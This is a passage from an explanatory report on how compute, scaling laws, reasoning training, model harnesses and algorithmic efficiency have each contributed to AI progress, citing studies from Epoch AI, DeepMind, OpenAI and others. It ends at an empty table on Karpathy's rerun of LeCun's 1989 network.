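The photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li had started building in 2007. Her team paid tens of thousands of people online to label pictures. Most carefully labelled collections at the time held a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of images.

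Compute and data were the bottleneck in 1989, but by 2011 they were available to anyone who wanted to try, so they don't explain why AlexNet won rather than another entry. All the entrants had the same photographs, the contest had been running since 2010, and a suitable GPU cost a few hundred dollars. The other teams lacked efficient code for training a big network, and most did not expect such a network to win.

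Larger networks also ran into problems that more compute could not solve. In 2015 a team at Microsoft found that an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its training pictures. The team added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, so that those layers only have to learn a correction to it. The shortcuts let the team train networks with up to 152 layers, and combining several of these networks cut the ImageNet error to 3.6 per cent.

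### The growth of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend steepens around 2010 without a sudden jump, and the results barely change if the new era starts instead in 2012, the year of AlexNet. The data therefore cannot show whether AlexNet caused the change or was an early product of it.

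The more recent figure is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold each year, or doubling about every five months. At that rate it grows almost ten-million-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every two years.

Chips for neural networks have improved faster than Moore's law, but not nearly fast enough to account for the gap. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

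Moravec expected AI to improve as computers of a given price became faster, but higher spending now matters more than falling prices. This spending also makes cause and effect harder to separate. Companies raised their budgets because earlier networks had worked, so part of the growth in compute is a result of better methods.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss changes with compute by training many transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text.

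A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent. A loss of 1.9 raises this to 15 per cent.

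The loss fell smoothly as a power law in model size, data and compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Multiplying compute by ten cut the loss by about 11 per cent, whatever the starting amount. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. For a given model size, the number and width of the layers made little difference within a wide range.

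Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at the AI company DeepMind with more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss after training.
- N is the number of weights in the network.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty.
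- A and a determine how much loss the network's limited size adds, and how quickly this shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for the limited amount of text.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. (E and A here are unrelated to the effective compute and efficiency in E = A × C.) Doubling the number of weights cuts the size term by about a fifth, and doubling the text cuts the data term by about a fifth. Neither change affects the other term, so a developer who increases only the weights or only the text eventually gains almost nothing from further increases.

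A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more training text. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so doubling the network's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would train a network 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, in this case by a factor of about 3.2.

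They tested this by training a network called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Putting the two networks into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
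| Loss from limited size (A/Nᵃ) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data (B/Dᵇ) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. If its developers had made it 1 per cent smaller and used the freed compute to train it on 1 per cent more text, the size term would have risen by 0.34 per cent of 0.052, and the data term would have fallen by about four times as much, 0.28 per cent of 0.251. At the best split between size and text, these two changes cancel out, so a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ. Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). When a and b are equal, the best N and D both grow with the square root of C.

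The published values of a and b are not quite equal, and they imply that even Chinchilla should have been smaller. That contradicts the paper's other two methods of estimating the best split. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of the paper's graphs, refitted the formula and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which support equal growth.

Chinchilla also outscored Gopher, GPT-3 and a network with 530 billion weights on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and professional subjects, it got 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

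*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier error to Kaplan and colleagues extrapolating from the early stages of many training runs instead of from finished runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. The loss partway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point.

Hoffmann's rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Developers now often go far above 20, because the rule minimises only the compute used in training, and a small network is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

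Chinchilla counts as algorithmic progress because it got a better result from the same compute. It was hardly a conceptual insight, though, since it used the same kind of network and only divided the compute budget differently. Finding the right split also took a lot of compute, because it required training hundreds of models.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger networks of an existing kind, trained on more data, will keep gaining new abilities without further conceptual insights. Sutskever was among its early proponents, telling a conference in December 2014 that a large dataset and a very big neural network guaranteed success. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known statement of the hypothesis in May 2020, just after OpenAI described GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling curves that January, so anyone could extrapolate them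 and check the predictions against the next model.

OpenAI's GPT series is the closest thing to a test of what happens when neural networks are made larger. Each generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or compute, so the compute figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | What was new |
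|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | About 10²¹ | Wrote coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Picked up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Unpublished | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Passed many professional exams |

GPT-3 is the cleaner test of scale because its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Its loss was close to the curve extrapolated from smaller models. It scored 44 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25 per cent, and GPT-4 later scored 86 per cent.

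GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in ways that OpenAI did not disclose. It also had extra training on human feedback, but that does not explain the exam results. In OpenAI's tests, the model averaged 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exams before this training and 74.0 per cent after it.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a more exacting test. Before training GPT-4, the company used the same methods to train a series of small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve to their losses on a body of internal code. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any results from it, the team extended the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

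This is impressive, and nothing Moravec or McCarthy wrote in earlier decades allowed so precise a forecast. But it was a forecast of loss, not of the abilities people use language models for. GPT-3 answered two-digit addition problems correctly every time and three-digit ones 80 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion weights, trained in the same way, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and almost never managed three digits. The loss curve between the two models is smooth and gives no sign that a network of a certain size will start to add.

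The way people score answers is part of the reason that gradual improvement can look sudden. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and a single wrong token spoils it. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per token, it gets the whole answer right 60 per cent of the time. Forecasters can use a smoother measure, and OpenAI did predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It could not do this for everything. On one test in which earlier models had become worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend and scored almost perfectly.

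The advocates of scaling were right that larger networks would keep gaining abilities, which Minsky had doubted, but they could not predict which abilities would appear or when. Their claim that no further ideas would be needed is harder to assess, because after GPT-3 the leading companies changed their methods and their budgets at the same time.

### Models that reason at length

To compare models across these changes, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that a typical benchmark is useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the easy ones to the hard ones. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August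 2025) scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, as with chess ratings.

In September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's scale was still 130. OpenAI then released o1-preview and o1-mini, which score 135.8 and 136.6. The record rose by about six points at once, as much as the older kind of model gains in a year. The estimates are uncertain (o1-mini's range is 133 to 138), but the full version of o1 reached 142.7 in December.

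These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI taught o1 to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's previous model.

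OpenAI's o1 combined two existing ideas. Reinforcement learning goes back to the 1950s, and in 2022 researchers at Google had shown that language models do better on arithmetic problems if they first write out the steps. But nobody had published a way of combining the two that worked this well. o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question, which gave developers two new uses for compute. Its success therefore depended on both a new method and more compute, and the method was valuable largely because it created those uses.

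The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best comparison, because it published models with and without the extra training. DeepSeek-V3, of December 2024, scores 133.1 on the index. R1, which DeepSeek made from the same underlying network a month later, scores 139.7. DeepSeek reports that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it used for V3. R1 also uses more compute per question, because it writes much longer answers.

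Google gained much less from the same change. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in January 2025, scores about one point more than the ordinary version. The method also seems to need a network that is already strong. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a much smaller network, the network solved 47 per cent of the AIME problems. The same small network solved 73 per cent when it was trained on R1's written solutions instead. If that result is general, researchers who had tried this kind of training on the language models of 2019 would probably have concluded that it was a poor idea.

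Since o1 came out, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. This gap probably overstates the effect of lengthy reasoning, because companies put their best efforts into reasoning models from 2025 on, and the slower rate is for an approach they had largely abandoned. Epoch AI also estimates that progress on the index sped up in April 2024, five months before o1, so something else may have contributed, or the estimated date may be imprecise.

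### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a very large network without the new reasoning training. It scores 137.6 on the index, 11 points more than GPT-4, so making the network larger still helped. But two months earlier, o1 had scored five points more than GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

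GPT-5 followed in August and scored 150. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train either model, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. That would make GPT-5 the first in the series to use less than its predecessor.

According to Epoch, companies used to put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training, in which a network learns to predict text, as into post-training, which covers everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning. The new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. The figures are rough because the saving varies between benchmarks and Epoch had little data to estimate it from.

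According to this account, OpenAI did more post-training on a smaller network because that gave a greater improvement per dollar. It could not do as much post-training on a network as large as GPT-4.5 because the experiments would have taken too long while competitors were releasing better models.

The record of other leading models is similar. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Had they followed the fivefold annual trend, they would have used about 56 times as much. OpenAI's o3, one of these models, scores 147, 21 points more than GPT-4, and growth in the final training run cannot account for most of that gain.

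Compute still mattered. The new methods made GPT-5 cheaper to train than it would otherwise have been, but finding them took a great many experiments and was getting more expensive. Epoch's figures cover only the final run, not those experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users.

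A source of gains that needs little compute also tends to run out. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 per cent of the budget would match pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would need a larger total budget. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

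OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* that the model was its first to be trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. The total compute also depends on how long the training run lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and to large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. The design may also have changed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls Astra "lightly looped", which suggests that it passes data through some of its layers more than once.

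### The software around the model

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show progress from a source other than a larger network or more compute. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with a person.

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier moves and reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which kept the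 model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

The higher score also cost less to achieve, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the second was about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, well above its best result in the first.

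OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier in tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model also could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced only a sixth as much output.

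OpenAI has an interest in tests that favour its own settings, but ARC Prize's results with Astra point to the same conclusion. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. This claim deserves less weight because the company was testing its own product.

The network matters as well as the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is the fairer comparison and still a very large gain in two months. With its reasoning restored, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games, so remembering more was not enough to make it play like Astra.

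Letting a program keep its earlier reasoning is hardly a conceptual insight, but it saved compute. It counts as algorithmic progress, though studies of training runs cannot detect it because the weights stay the same. It also means that a benchmark score measures the network and the software around it together. Some of a model's apparent limits may be limits of that software, and a gain that the old network could have made may be attributed to its next version.

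OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cut its input and output prices by only 20 per cent, so most of the saving must come from the model using fewer tokens or more cached tokens, which are cheaper. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they cover the cost of using the model, not of training it.

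Epoch AI reported the same day that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest scores on its index. It had also tested six models, including these two, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

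## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

Comparisons such as the one between Chinchilla and Gopher show that methods improved, but not how fast they improved on average or what share of overall progress they account for. To estimate both, researchers have fitted formulas to the published results of a hundred or more models at once.

### How the method works

1. Collect many models that people have scored on the same test, and note each one's date and training compute.
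2. Fit a scaling law to the scores, with an extra term for the year.
3. Work out how much more compute would have improved the scores as much as one year did, and call that the year's algorithmic progress.

Suppose the fit shows that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that models with equal compute gain 5 points a year. A year then raises the score as much as half of a tenfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves about every seven months.

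To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, a researcher needs models from the same year trained with different amounts of compute, and models from different years trained with similar amounts. Such cases are fairly scarce. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al.) acknowledges that developers tended to introduce better methods and bigger training runs at the same time.

The year term stands for everything apart from compute that changed over time, so it is a residual, like the one from which economists estimate productivity. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called the productivity residual a measure of our ignorance, because it also contains whatever economists left out or measured badly.

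In AI, the remainder includes better training data and changes in how people run the tests. For instance, later language models can usually use more of the preceding text to predict the next word, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation in Ho's paper, the yearly gain from this was 10 to 60 per cent as large as the gain from all the measured algorithmic progress. Some of it is algorithmic, since handling long texts efficiently took new methods, but that share can't be estimated from the year term.

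### Results for images and text

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the method to 124 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Most papers on such networks do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from each network's design and the number of images it processed. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8.

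Hernandez and Brown had used a simpler method in 2020. They measured how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, and found that this amount halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result depends heavily on the accuracy chosen as the target. They calculate a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 per cent, but only about three weeks for 88 per cent. An old network might never reach 88 per cent, however much compute it had, so a high target makes almost all the progress appear to come from better methods.

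Ho's team studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on Wikipedia articles or on a standard collection of news text. They used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but multiplied the number of weights and the amount of text by factors that grow every year. If a 2020 network used its weights twice as well as a 2018 network, for example, the formula would count each of its weights as two of the older network's. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose a simple one that accurately predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting.

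The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.4). The data did not show whether networks had become more efficient in their use of weights or of training text. The answer varied with the sample, though the combined gain stayed fairly steady.

Those intervals were too narrow. Using updated data, Epoch AI has since given a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same study, with the central estimate still at about 3.

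### From efficiency to shares

Ho's team extrapolated the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and got a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with growth in compute of about seven orders of magnitude. In the formula E = A × C, this gives:

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ 22,000 + log₁₀ 10,000,000 = 4.34 + 7 = 11.34

The share of algorithms is 4.34/11.34, or 38 per cent, and the share of compute is 62 per cent.

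These shares are less exact than they look. Ho's paper sets the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms against a millionfold growth in compute, which makes the shares 42 per cent for algorithms and 58 per cent for compute. It bases the millionfold figure on a doubling time of six months, but nine years at that rate gives 18 doublings, or only about 260,000-fold growth, which would make the shares 44 and 56 per cent.

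The gain in efficiency is much more uncertain. A halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold over nine years, while a 22,000-fold gain requires a halving time of 7.5 months. The ends of the original interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, would give gains of 190-fold and 17-million-fold. If compute grew by a factor of 10 million, algorithms' share could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, and Epoch AI's later interval would allow an even wider range.

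### The Shapley value

Both studies also divide the credit by a second method, the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players who achieve more together than separately. An input's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could have arrived.

In the invented example from the first section, the old method scored 10 on the old machine and 20 on the new one, and the new method scored 12 and 80. With two inputs there are two possible orders:

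| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to the method |
|---|---|---|
| New machine first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| New method first | 80 − 12 = 68 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 39 | 31 |

Compute therefore gets 56 per cent of the gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu chose this rule because no other rule has all of its attractive properties. For example, the shares always add up to the whole gain, and two inputs that contribute equally get equal credit. These properties make the division seem fair, but someone could just as consistently divide the 70 points in proportion to what each input achieves alone, which is 10 points for the machine and 2 for the method. Compute would then get 58 points and the method 12, from the same four scores.

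The two studies calculated Shapley values from their fitted formulas for pairs of well-known models. This table gives some of their results, with compute and data added together:

| Older and newer model | Better methods | More compute and data |
|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | |
| AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% |
| AlexNet (2012) to ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) to ViT-e (2022) | 34% | 66% |
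| **Text** | | |
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 7% | 93% |

(ResNet-50 is one of the Microsoft networks with shortcuts between layers, ViT-e is a large transformer for images, and the recurrent network is a simpler forerunner of the LSTM.)

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and compute had contributed about equally to progress in image recognition. Ho's team attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the progress in language models to larger networks and more text, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

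Ho's paper therefore supports two different figures for the share of algorithms. The calculation with effective compute gives 42 per cent, which is a share of the orders of magnitude in an average trend. The comparison between the 2012 network and GPT-3 gives 19 per cent, which is a share of the fall in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) between those two models. A percentage quoted from this literature is ambiguous unless the writer says which of these quantities it is a share of.

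In both studies, better methods account for a smaller share of progress in the later pairs. This need not mean that researchers were running out of ideas, because the share can shrink while algorithms improve at the same rate, as compute is growing faster. Ho's team checked whether efficiency grew more slowly after certain dates and found no clear slowdown. Efficiency may even have grown slightly faster after 2018, when transformers were spreading.

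### When methods and budgets go together

These formulas assume that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. This is false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the assumption can seriously distort the results if the quality of a developer's methods is related to its budget.

If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the budgets. It therefore overestimates the effect of compute and attributes too little improvement to the year term, which makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

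The opposite can also happen. A company with poor methods may spend heavily to keep up, while a rival with better methods already has the leading model and sees no need to spend as much. Large budgets then look less useful than they are, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

To find out how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's data and generated artificial scores on the assumption that efficiency improved by 45 per cent a year. A simplified version of Ho's method should have recovered that figure, but it gave 16.5 per cent when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 per cent when they went with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The error also depends on how much methods differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, so these numbers are only illustrations.

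The direction of the real correlation is hard to know, but the best clue comes from controlled experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used the same methods throughout their experiments, found an exponent of about 0.37 for the benefit of more text. Ho's historical data gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of a year divided by this exponent, so if 0.37 is right and the effect of a year stays the same, the estimate from Ho's data is about nine times too high.

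At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, and the share of algorithms would fall from 38 to about 6 per cent. But Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team had already suggested one, which is that about 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which the competing scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Still, Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that Whitfill's argument was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

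### An estimate from model families

A partial remedy is to measure the effect of compute only among models that share the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with three families of language models from Meta, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta used the same methods for all the models within a family but trained some with more compute.

The paper uses the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale of capability, then relates capability to compute with this formula:

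capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the effect of compute, estimated from the Llama families, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in methods and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The range around this figure runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50 times a year. Much of it comes from differences between the model families. The first two imply gains of 4 to 5 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies about 20, and Ho and colleagues could not find out why. Each family had only four models, so the estimate of k depends on twelve models from one company.

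The estimate also depends on which models one follows over time. The most capable model at a given date may have mediocre methods and a huge budget. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b, they estimated about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models released between 2023 and 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, looked for models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through these models to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

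The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year. A weighted average was 57-fold, which is rounded up in the title. The median is more believable because the average depends heavily on one score, 45 points, where six models released within seven months imply a 30,000-fold fall a year. Without that score, the weighted average would be about 25-fold and the median would hardly change.

Comparing models released close together can produce implausible rates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in compute every month would compound to a 240-million-fold reduction in a year. The more likely explanation for the difference is that xAI used far more compute than it needed to.

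In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result came mainly from two models with unusually poor methods, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

Other objections were stronger. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on popular benchmarks, or trained them on data that contained the answers. Many later models also reason at length, so they use less compute in training but more each time they answer a question. The critic still agreed that Ho's earlier figure of 3 times a year was too low for the quantity Scher was measuring.

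That quantity is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to do something that a model has already done. It differs from frontier progress, the extent to which better methods help developers do something no model has done before. A catch-up rate of 16 or 60 times a year does not imply the same rate at the frontier.

Catching up is easier for two reasons. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, and the usual figures for the smaller model's training compute leave out the compute used for the strong model. Developers also know that the goal is achievable, and the strong model's developer may even publish how it was done. Neither advantage helps a developer trying to build the strongest model. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon smaller companies can match today's best models, but they probably overstate the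 contribution of better methods at the frontier.

Researchers can calculate catch-up progress from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because no one has trained a 2012 design with a modern budget, which would show how much methods have improved since then.

Put in the same units, the main estimates are:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
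|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Many benchmarks, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

The MIRI range is an 80 per cent interval around Scher's overall guess of 20 times for the following year, a guess that also takes other studies into account. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho guesses about 10 times a year when training after the text-prediction stage is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. As a simple check, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025 that used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU. The difference implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

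The later estimates are higher partly because they use benchmark scores, which reflect some of the training done after text prediction. Ho's 2024 study deliberately excluded that training. The rise in the estimates from 3 to 6 or 16 is therefore weak evidence that methods are improving faster than before.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without any more compute. They do so in 49 per cent of the simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli found that this rate contributes more to the uncertainty in the outcome than all the other inputs combined.

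### Individual ideas and missing comparisons

Even a precise estimate of the year term would not show which ideas mattered, and these studies include too few models to distinguish steady refinement from a few large inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore assumed a constant rate of progress, but they warn readers not to conclude that the real rate was constant.

Ho's team did try to measure the effect of one idea, the transformer, separately. They added a term to their formula for whether a model was a transformer, and estimated that the design was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. They could attempt this because 103 of the models were transformers and 127 were not. Most improvements spread quickly and alongside others, so there is no group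 of otherwise similar models without them. If the transformer also made it practical to train much larger networks, as they suggest it may have, some of the gain they attribute to compute is due to the transformer.

The figures also don't show what would have happened without the growth in compute. Read literally, the 22,000-fold gain means that methods from 2014 could match a 2023 model if they had 22,000 times its compute. Nobody has tried this, and Ho's team found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. The figure also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, but Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a hundredfold gain in small networks. If many of the new methods save compute mainly in large training runs, part of the measured algorithmic progress would not have occurred if compute budgets had stayed at their 2014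 level.

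## Experiments that rerun old methods or remove new ones

Researchers can more directly measure how much methods have improved by retraining an old network or by putting old parts back into a modern one. Large training runs are expensive, so these experiments are small. But the experimenter can hold data and compute fixed and change only the method, which is impossible with historical records.

### LeCun's 1989 network on a laptop

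In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a rerun of LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Training took three days on LeCun's workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. A powerful GPU was slower than the laptop because the network is too small to use the GPU's full capacity.

Karpathy could not copy the experiment exactly, because nobody seems to have kept the original images and the 1989 paper leaves out some details of the design. He took the same number of digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the original 16 by 16 pixels. His network misclassified 82 of the 2,007 test images, or 4.1 per cent, compared with the 5.0 per cent LeCun had reported.

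Karpathy then added later methods one after another, keeping the same images and the same size of network.

| Methods, each added to those above | Mistakes in 2,007 |
|---|---|
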